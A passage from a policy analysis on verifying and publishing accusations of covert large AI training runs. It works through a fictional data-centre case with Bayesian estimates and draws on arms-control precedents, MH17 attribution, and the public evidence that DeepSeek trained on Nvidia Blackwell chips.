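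The accused government should then see enough of the evidence to respond to it, and have a fixed time to do so. The Chemical Weapons Convention gives a government ten days to reply to another's request for clarification. The verifier should weigh the reply by how much of it can be checked. A bare denial is very weak evidence, but a list of paying customers would be strong evidence if the customers confirmed it and the building's network traffic was consistent with it.

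If doubts remain, an inspection should look for evidence that would differ depending on which explanation is true. At Kumchang-ri, the tunnels' dimensions mattered because a reactor needs a certain amount of space. In the fictional building, inspectors would need to check how much data goes to and from customers, look for saved copies of a partly trained model, and clamp probes on some of the chips' power cables while the chips were running. Counting the chips wouldn't distinguish training from serving customers. Inspectors should then compare what they find with the predictions the verifier listed for each explanation at the start.

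Before making any accusation, the verifier should give the whole file, including the data that analysts decided not to use, to a reviewer whose job is to argue for the accused. In 1997 such a reviewer might have asked about the station at Kevo, and in the yellow rain case about the comparison samples. The verifier should have to answer the reviewer's objections in writing, since colleagues can easily ignore someone who is paid to disagree.

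Outside scientists did this job in both cases, because they could get seismic records or yellow samples themselves. Outsiders would rarely have meter readings or cloud records from a suspected AI site, so an official reviewer with access to secret material matters more in AI cases.

Finally, when the verifier makes an accusation, it should name the findings that would lead it to withdraw the charge, set a date for reviewing the case, and give the decision to someone who didn't make the original judgement. The CIA marked its November 1997 statement for use only in response to questions. The Arms Control Association's *Testing the CTB Regime* criticised the statement for being late and quiet, and for defending the agency more than it explained the tremor. A withdrawal should go to everyone who received the accusation, and should make clear whether the verifier now thinks the charge is false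 or just can't prove it.

The verifier also needs to tell officials on its own side about the correction. In October 1997, more than a month after the intelligence committee had dropped the link with the test site, a senior White House official still told Smith that the tremor was "more likely than not explosive".

### What an inspection or a refusal is worth

The chance of an illegal training run in the fictional building stood at 23 percent, or odds of 30 to 99. Suppose that inspectors visit and find nothing, that they would miss a real run one time in ten, and that an innocent building always passes:

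(30 / 99) x 0.1 = 3 / 99, or a probability of 3 percent

The probability is below the 4.8 percent threshold for an inspection, so the verifier should close the case unless it gets new evidence. It is still higher than the initial 1 percent because the inspectors might have missed something and the earlier evidence still counts.

Now suppose that the government refuses to let them in. The figure of 38 percent given earlier for a refusal assumed that 45 percent of innocent governments would refuse. If only 30 percent would, compared with 90 percent of guilty ones, a refusal is three times as likely from a guilty government:

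(30 / 99) x 3 = 90 / 99, or a probability of 48 percent

That is a strong reason to keep investigating, but it falls well short of the 90 percent needed for an accusation with sanctions. If the agreement makes refusal itself a breach, the verifier can announce that breach in the meantime.

Innocent governments have many reasons to refuse inspections. A site may hold military secrets, and inspectors may be spies. A company may fear for its trade secrets, or the government may have no legal power to make the company admit inspectors. Agreeing to one visit may invite requests for more. In the summer of 1997, shortly before it accused Russia, the United States rejected a suggestion to let international observers watch its own experiments in Nevada. According to Smith, a senior Pentagon official called the idea unnecessary, not cost-effective and "not prudent".

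A refusal to allow inspection can be weak evidence of guilt. In 1993 North Korea refused to let the International Atomic Energy Agency visit two suspected nuclear waste sites, after laboratory samples had suggested that it had made more plutonium than it admitted. In November 1998 it did not meet American terms for access to the tunnels at Kumchang-ri, but those turned out to be empty. According to the Arms Control Association, North Korean officials told the Americans that the tunnels had a national security purpose. The officials may also have realized that they could get something in return for access.

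### Violators who play for time

Every safeguard against false accusations also gives a guilty government more time. When North Korea joined the nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty in December 1985, it had 18 months to sign an inspection agreement. Froscher recounts that it got another 18 months because the International Atomic Energy Agency had sent it the wrong documents, and then it missed the second deadline too. Inspectors first reached Yongbyon in May 1992 and learned that North Korea had already extracted some plutonium.

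Delay can also make an inspection less informative. If a violator given several extra weeks could remove the evidence half the time, inspectors would miss a real run 55 percent of the time instead of 10 percent. A clean result would then lower the probability of a run at the fictional building only from 23 to 14 percent. The nine-month wait at Kumchang-ri mattered less because it would have been hard to remove a reactor and leave only bare rock.

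Deadlines help if missing one has a consequence. An agreement could treat a late reply as a refusal and allow the inspection to go ahead without it. Under the Chemical Weapons Convention, a host has to let challenge inspectors into the site within 108 hours of their arrival in the country. In that time, the fictional building could complete about a ninth of an illegal training run.

The verifier could also freeze the site while it investigates. In the scheme that Koopmanschap and Barten describe, operators switch off chips whose use nobody can verify, and inspectors check continuously that they stay off. A freeze stops a violator from gaining by arguing, but if the probability of guilt is 23 percent, about three out of four frozen sites would be innocent. At the rental price of $2.50 an hour used earlier, 7,000 idle H100s would cost their owner $420,000 a day. An agreement could offer compensation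 to owners whom the investigation clears, which would also make owners less likely to resist a freeze.

A freeze has worked before, within limits. IAEA inspectors stayed at Yongbyon from November 1994 to December 2002 to monitor a freeze at five North Korean nuclear plants. The freeze did not stop work on uranium enrichment elsewhere, and it was easy to reverse. North Korea announced on 12 December 2002 that it was restarting Yongbyon, and by the end of June 2003 it had extracted enough plutonium for four or five weapons. A freeze on AI chips would be even easier to reverse, because chips would take much less time to restart.

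Continuous monitoring is a milder alternative. The owner could keep the building running if it accepted a meter on the power supply and probes on the chips until the investigation ended. A violator could pause its training while these devices were in place, but then it would gain nothing at that site from the delay.

The verifier also has to monitor what leaves the site, whichever method it uses. The Chemical Weapons Convention requires a host to start recording the vehicles that leave a suspected site no later than 12 hours after inspectors arrive in the country. That would reveal lorries full of chips, but an operator can send a partly trained model out over a network. A freeze should therefore cover the building's storage and outside connections as well as its chips, or the operator could finish the training somewhere else.

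## Publishing a finding that others can check

Most readers of a finding took no part in the investigation, and some will have good reason to distrust the verifier. They need to know how likely the charge is to be true and to have some way of testing it.

### Words and percentages

In 1951 American intelligence agencies described a Soviet-bloc attack on Yugoslavia that year as a "serious possibility". Sherman Kent, a senior CIA analyst, wrote in *Words of Estimative Probability* (1964) that he had meant odds of about 65 to 35 in favour of an attack, but a State Department official had taken the phrase to mean something much less likely. When Kent asked the colleagues who had approved the wording what odds they had meant, their answers ranged from 20 to 80 percent.

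American intelligence agencies now use a fixed scale from ICD 203, *Analytic Standards* (2015), a directive issued by the Office of the Director of National Intelligence (ODNI), which oversees them.

| Probability | Term | Alternative term | The fictional building |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1–5% | Almost no chance | Remote | 4%, after a day of meter readings without an alarm |
| 5–20% | Very unlikely | Highly improbable | 19%, the full charge, with operator and state |
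| 20–45% | Unlikely | Improbable | 23%, an illegal run, after correcting for the broker |
| 45–55% | Roughly even chance | Roughly even odds | 55%, before that correction |
| 55–80% | Likely | Probable | |
| 80–95% | Very likely | Highly probable | 84%, after a meter alarm |
| 95–99% | Almost certain | Nearly certain | |

The 55 percent figure is on the boundary between "roughly even chance" and "likely". Before rounding it is 54.8 percent, which falls under "roughly even chance", but figures based on so many guesses aren't precise enough to support that distinction. The 23 percent figure falls under "unlikely", which many readers would take as a reason to drop the case, even though 23 percent is well above the threshold for an inspection.

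A scale of probability terms helps only if readers know what each term means. Wintle and colleagues (2019), in *Verbal Probabilities*, showed 924 people statements containing the ICD 203 terms and asked what probabilities they conveyed. Without guidance, the answers agreed with the official ranges 32 percent of the time. Printing the range in brackets after each term raised this to 66 percent, but a link to the full table made little difference. The official ranges may be part of the problem. Ho, Budescu and colleagues (2015), in *Improving the communication of uncertainty in climate science and intelligence analysis*, built scales from how people already understood the words, and readers understood these better than the scales American and British intelligence bodies were using.

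An opinion article in The Cipher Brief calls the ICD 203 scale restrictive and cumbersome, and argues that a customer often needs to know only that something is "likely, and more than probable". But "likely" and "probable" mean the same thing on that scale, so the article shows the kind of misunderstanding the scale is supposed to prevent. A verifier should therefore print the numerical probability next to the word.

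Confidence is different from probability. If a coin has landed heads in 5,000 of 10,000 tosses, the estimated chance of heads on the next toss is 50 percent. The estimate is the same for a bent coin that nobody has tossed, since nobody can tell which side it favours. The first estimate deserves high confidence, but the second deserves low confidence because a few tosses could change it a great deal. ODNI bases confidence on the quality and quantity of the evidence and the logic behind the judgement, and forbids analysts to put a confidence level and a probability in the same sentence. Otherwise, a hurried reader of "high confidence that an attack is unlikely" might remember only "high" and "attack".

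### The claim that DeepSeek used banned chips

The accusation that DeepSeek trained a model on smuggled Nvidia chips is about export law, since no rule limited the size of its training runs. The case is still useful for studying how to publish a finding, because the first accusers showed almost no evidence and an outsider later found some.

In December 2025, The Information's *DeepSeek is Using Banned Nvidia Chips in Race to Build Next Model* reported, citing six unnamed people, that DeepSeek was using several thousand smuggled Blackwell chips. According to The Decoder's *Deepseek reportedly using thousands of smuggled Nvidia chips for AI training*, dealers allegedly took apart servers abroad, moved them through customs under false pretences and reassembled them in China. Bloomberg's *DeepSeek Has Used Banned Nvidia Chips, The Information Says* (2025) adds that the servers had first passed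 inspection in data centres in countries that allowed their sale.

Nvidia replied that it had seen no evidence of such "phantom datacenters" and had received no tips about them. It called the smuggling "far-fetched" but promised to pursue any tip, according to Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia decries far-fetched reports of smuggling in face of DeepSeek training reports*. The reply did little to settle whether the smuggling had happened, because it covered only what Nvidia knew and Nvidia had a commercial interest in the answer.

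On 23 February 2026 a senior Trump administration official told Reuters that DeepSeek had trained its forthcoming model on Nvidia's Blackwell chips, which were probably at its data centre in Inner Mongolia. The official wouldn't explain how the government knew or how DeepSeek got them, according to The Straits Times' *China’s DeepSeek trained AI model on Nvidia's best chip despite US ban*. DeepSeek didn't respond. A Chinese foreign ministry spokesperson said she wasn't aware of the circumstances, according to Telegraph India's *China's DeepSeek trained AI model on Nvidia's best chip despite US ban*.

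| Claim | December 2025 report | February 2026 official | Public technical evidence by December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek had the use of Blackwells | Yes, several thousand | Yes | Very strong |
| It trained the new model on them | Yes | Yes | Indirect |
| The chips were in China | Yes | Yes, probably Inner Mongolia | None |
| Smugglers brought them in | Yes | Declined to say | None |

The official didn't accuse the Chinese government of ordering or knowing about any of this.

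By March a reader could find dozens of articles making the accusation, but they came from at most two origins. Bloomberg was relaying The Information, and the two newspapers carried the same Reuters story. The official's mention of Inner Mongolia suggests a separate source, but the government might have spoken to some of the same six people. A careful reader who didn't know whether it had would have counted between one and two groups of evidence.

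Outsiders could test very little at that stage. A satellite image might have confirmed that there was a data centre in Inner Mongolia, but not which chips it held. The official also predicted that DeepSeek would remove technical traces of American chips from the model. If it did, finding no traces would not have counted against the accusation. Some people speculated that DeepSeek had switched to Chinese hardware. Daily Sabah's *Industry awaits DeepSeek's new model seen as test of China's AI* reported that the model could run on Huawei's chips, though that would not show which chips had trained it.

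The situation changed because DeepSeek published the model. ChinaTalk's *DeepSeek V4* reports that the model came out in April under a licence with few restrictions. Anyone could then examine its weights, and in November Will DePue published the analysis mentioned earlier, Unemployment Labs' *Top Chinese Frontier AI Models Carry the Fingerprint of Export-Controlled NVIDIA Blackwell*.

The traces date from before training begins. Software first fills the model with random-looking numbers, which it generates from a starting number called a seed. The chip divides this job among parallel workers, whose number depends on the chip's design. Kasanmascheff, in *DeepSeek AI Model Files Point to Training on Nvidia Blackwell Chips*, repeats DePue's simplified example, in which the first of 48 workers fills positions 1, 49 and 97, but the first of 40 workers fills positions 1, 41 and 81. Training later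 changes most of the numbers but leaves some almost untouched, such as those for symbols that never appear in the training data. DePue searched about six trillion combinations of seed and layout for the one that best reproduced the surviving pattern.

DePue then ran the recovered settings for V4-Flash, the smaller version of the new model, on real chips. A Blackwell B300 exactly reproduced 445 of 469 selected rows of numbers, while an older H100 couldn't reproduce the preserved rows. An AMD chip with half its processing units switched off can produce the same layout, but some calculations give slightly different results on AMD and Nvidia chips. *What the Blackwell fingerprint in Chinese AI models means* (Owen, 2026) reports that in 377 places where the results differ, V4-Flash matched Nvidia 363 times and never matched AMD. DePue's method also gave the right answer for all 24 models whose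 developers had disclosed their hardware.

A chance match is therefore not a serious possibility for V4-Flash. DeepSeek could still have created the starting numbers on Blackwells and trained on other hardware, though it would have had little obvious reason to. The match is also equally probable whether DeepSeek rented the chips abroad or smuggled them into China (a likelihood ratio of 1). Both explanations are plausible. A White House adviser said that another Chinese developer, Moonshot, had gained access to advanced Nvidia chips in Thailand, according to China Money Network's *China’s AI Ambitions Test US Curbs on Nvidia Chips* (2026). Stanciuc (2026), in *Trump officials fear a loophole let Chinese firms buy Nvidia Blackwells*, describes a third route, through Chinese companies' overseas subsidiaries.

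Trade statistics make smuggling in general more credible. *No Red Flags* (Nanos, Patel and Sherman, 2026) reports that the value of servers China records as arriving from Taiwan is 75 times the value Taiwan records sending to China. Much of the gap arises because China counts goods by where they were made, while Taiwan counts them by where it first ships them, so the gap suggests that goods pass through other countries. But these figures include ordinary servers and don't identify DeepSeek as a buyer.

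The legal question has also changed, without any new facts about the chips. For several years, renting them abroad appeared to be lawful. The US Commerce Department took the position in its November rule on rented computing power that supplying Chinese companies this way had been illegal since 2023, according to National Law Review's *BIS Buys a New Toaster* (2026). If that interpretation stands, someone may have broken the law even if no chip entered China.

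The public evidence shows that DeepSeek almost certainly used Blackwells to create V4-Flash's starting numbers and very likely trained the model on them. It gives no good basis for putting a probability on where the chips were. An accusation worded this way in February would have been less dramatic, but the later evidence would have confirmed its claim that DeepSeek used Blackwells.

DePue published his code, so others can repeat the work. Soha's *Phát hiện dấu vết chip NVIDIA Blackwell trong sáu mô hình AI* notes that by mid-November no outside group had fully repeated the tests on physical chips. Senior researchers at OpenAI and Anthropic had checked the results, but DePue didn't name them, and both companies compete with DeepSeek.

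### Showing evidence without exposing its source

The official in February may have had excellent evidence and a good reason to hide it. If the verifier published everything it knew about the fictional building, the broker would learn that somebody had passed on his records, and the electrician might go to prison. Publishing a technical method can also help developers evade it. Now that DePue has explained the fingerprint, a developer can avoid it by creating the starting numbers on an older chip. But if the verifier publishes nothing, everyone else has to take its word, and after Iraq they have reason not to.

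A government whose own satellites have spotted a site can direct people to a commercial satellite image of the same place. They can buy and examine that image without learning how good the government's secret images are. The commercial image itself still has to support the claim.

The verifier can also let trusted outside reviewers see the secret file and report on it. The reviewers should include people the accused government has no particular reason to distrust, and they should publish their names, which documents they saw and where they disagree with the verifier. They should also be able to question the people who handled the source, because a polished summary would hide the sort of problem that Curveball's reports had.

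An inspection can remove the need to reveal the source of a finding if inspectors find the same fact for themselves. In August 2002 an Iranian exile group announced that Iran was building a secret nuclear site at Natanz. An American research institute published commercial images of the site that December. In February 2003 the head of the International Atomic Energy Agency went there and saw centrifuges, so there was little need to know who had told the exiles.

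For the fictional building, the cooling equipment alone is just enough to justify an inspection, so the verifier could request a visit using only the commercial image. About 41 other buildings on the verifier's list have similar equipment, so the owner might wonder why inspectors chose this one. Visiting several of them in the same month would make the reason harder to guess.

In the public version, the verifier should not exaggerate the evidence to make up for what it has to keep confidential. It could give both figures, 4.8 percent from public evidence and 23 percent with the confidential material. It could also publish a digital fingerprint of the secret file, a short code that would change if anyone altered the file. Reviewers could later use the code to confirm that the verifier hadn't rewritten its case after the inspection, but not that the case was right.

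### What the MH17 investigators published

On 17 July 2014 a missile destroyed Malaysia Airlines flight MH17 over eastern Ukraine, killing all 298 people on board. Investigators published their conclusions one at a time. In 2015 the Dutch Safety Board identified the weapon as a Buk, a Russian-made anti-aircraft missile, but left guilt to a criminal inquiry. In 2016 a joint team from the Netherlands, Australia, Belgium, Malaysia and Ukraine concluded that the launcher had come from Russia and had fired from a field held by pro-Russian separatists. In 2018 the team traced the launcher to Russia's 53rd Anti-Aircraft Missile Brigade.

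The team showed the public much of its evidence, including intercepted calls and pictures of the launcher on the road. It pointed out marks on the vehicle that also appeared in videos of a Russian military convoy the month before. Bellingcat, which investigates using public sources, had already reached the same conclusion about the brigade from similar pictures. Outsiders could check the locations and compare the marks themselves. They could also check Russia's evidence, and Bellingcat found that satellite images from the Russian defence ministry didn't match the dates the ministry had given.

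The United States never published its satellite data on the launch, but it let Dutch military intelligence and a Dutch prosecutor examine the data. The Dutch agency wrote a statement that could be used in the criminal case.

A Dutch court convicted three men in their absence in 2022 and acquitted a fourth. The next year the joint team was unusually clear about how far up the chain of command its proof went. It reported strong indications that President Vladimir Putin had approved supplying the missile system, but said it didn't have enough evidence to prosecute anyone else.

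Openness didn't convince everybody. Russia denied responsibility throughout and objected that Ukraine, a party to the conflict, was on the team. Malaysia's prime minister, Mahathir Mohamad, dismissed the accusations as political in 2019, although Malaysia was also on the team. An AI verifier would also have less evidence to show, because a training run happens indoors, where passersby can't film it as they can a missile launcher on a public road.

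### Who should issue the finding

| Issuer | Main advantage | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| One state | Its own intelligence and a quick decision | Readers have to trust an interested party |
| Coalition | Harder to dismiss as one rival's complaint | Members may all depend on one state's intelligence |
| Joint US-China commission | Both governments examine the same file | Either can block a finding against itself |
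| Independent technical body | Less to gain from the result | Relies on others for intelligence and access |

The American agencies that accused six Chinese companies of distillation in September 2026 acted for a single state. An accusation from a coalition would have carried more weight, but only if some members had checked the evidence themselves. If ten governments sign a statement after reading the same American briefing, it still rests on one source.

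The Cold War offers an example of how a joint commission might work. In 1972 the United States and the Soviet Union set up the Standing Consultative Commission to discuss in private whether each was keeping its arms control promises. In 1983 American satellites found a large radar near Krasnoyarsk, where the treaty on missile defences did not allow a radar of that type. The Soviet Union insisted that the radar was for tracking objects in space, and admitted the breach only in 1989. The two sides could argue their cases in the commission, but it could not issue a verdict that either of them opposed.

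Researchers and companies have proposed independent bodies to attribute cyberattacks. In 2017 Brad Smith, Microsoft's president, called for an organisation that would investigate attacks by states and publish the evidence, much as the International Atomic Energy Agency does for nuclear programmes. The same year Davis and colleagues at RAND, an American research institute, proposed a version in *Stateless Attribution*, a study that Microsoft funded. Their consortium would consist of technical experts from companies and universities, with no formal role for governments, and would publish its methods and evidence so that other experts could review them.

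Leaving governments out would make the consortium look more neutral, but governments hold much of the best evidence, particularly about who gave the orders. They may not want to share it, or to let outsiders decide when an accusation becomes public. The companies have interests too, since they sell security products and want contracts in many countries. Eichensehr (2020), in *The Law and Politics of Cyberattack Attribution*, prefers to leave attribution to many separate governments, companies and researchers who can check one another. She wants international law to require states to publish enough evidence for this checking.

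That approach works less well for covert training. Many companies can study the same malicious software, whereas only inspectors can enter a suspected data centre. A technical body with rights of access would therefore be best placed to publish findings on the first three elements of the charge: the chips, the training and the size of the run. It could also name the operator if the records supported that. Governments could then publish their own judgements about the state's role, which depend much more on secret intelligence. Readers could accept the technical finding without accepting the political one.

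### A model finding for the fictional building

The finding below uses the invented evidence available before any inspection or power measurement. It is too weak to support an accusation, so the verifier would send it to the body that approves inspections.

The dissent comes from analysts who prefer the earlier three-way comparison, which lists hidden sites serving paying customers separately. With the broker's material counted as one source, that comparison gives:

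- covert training: 0.01 x 1 x 0.12 = 0.0012
- serving customers: 0.04 x 1 x 0.12 = 0.0048
- anything else: 0.95 x 0.17 x 0.016 = 0.0026

Covert training makes up 14 percent of the total, and the two kinds of AI site together make up 70 percent.

| Part | Text of the finding |
|---|---|
| Judgement | It is unlikely (20–45 percent; best estimate 23 percent) that anyone has used this building for a training run above 10^25 operations. |
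| Range | 7 to 48 percent, for starting probabilities between 0.25 and 3 percent. |
| Confidence | Low. Nobody has entered the building or measured its power use, and much of the evidence has one origin. |
| Elements | Chips, training and size together: 23 percent. Named operator, if those are true: 90 percent. State direction or knowledge, if all of those are true: 90 percent. Full charge: 19 percent, or very unlikely. |
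| Public evidence | A commercial image shows cooling equipment that a fifth of innocent buildings also have. Likelihood ratio: 5. |
| Confidential evidence | Several items that may share an origin, which we count as one group. Likelihood ratio: 6. Without this group, the estimate is 4.8 percent. |
| Main alternative | The building contains AI chips that serve paying customers. Our evidence does not distinguish this from training. |
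| Dissent | Some analysts put covert training at 14 percent (very unlikely). They think it likely (70 percent) that the building contains AI chips, which would breach the duty to declare large computing sites. |
| What would change the judgement | A day of meter readings without an alarm would lower the estimate to about 4 percent, and an inspection that found nothing would lower it to about 3 percent. A meter alarm would raise it to between 57 and 84 percent, depending on how many similar factories have machinery with a regular rhythm. |
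| Recommendation | Inspect the building. Make no public accusation. Review this finding within 30 days, or as soon as inspectors report. |
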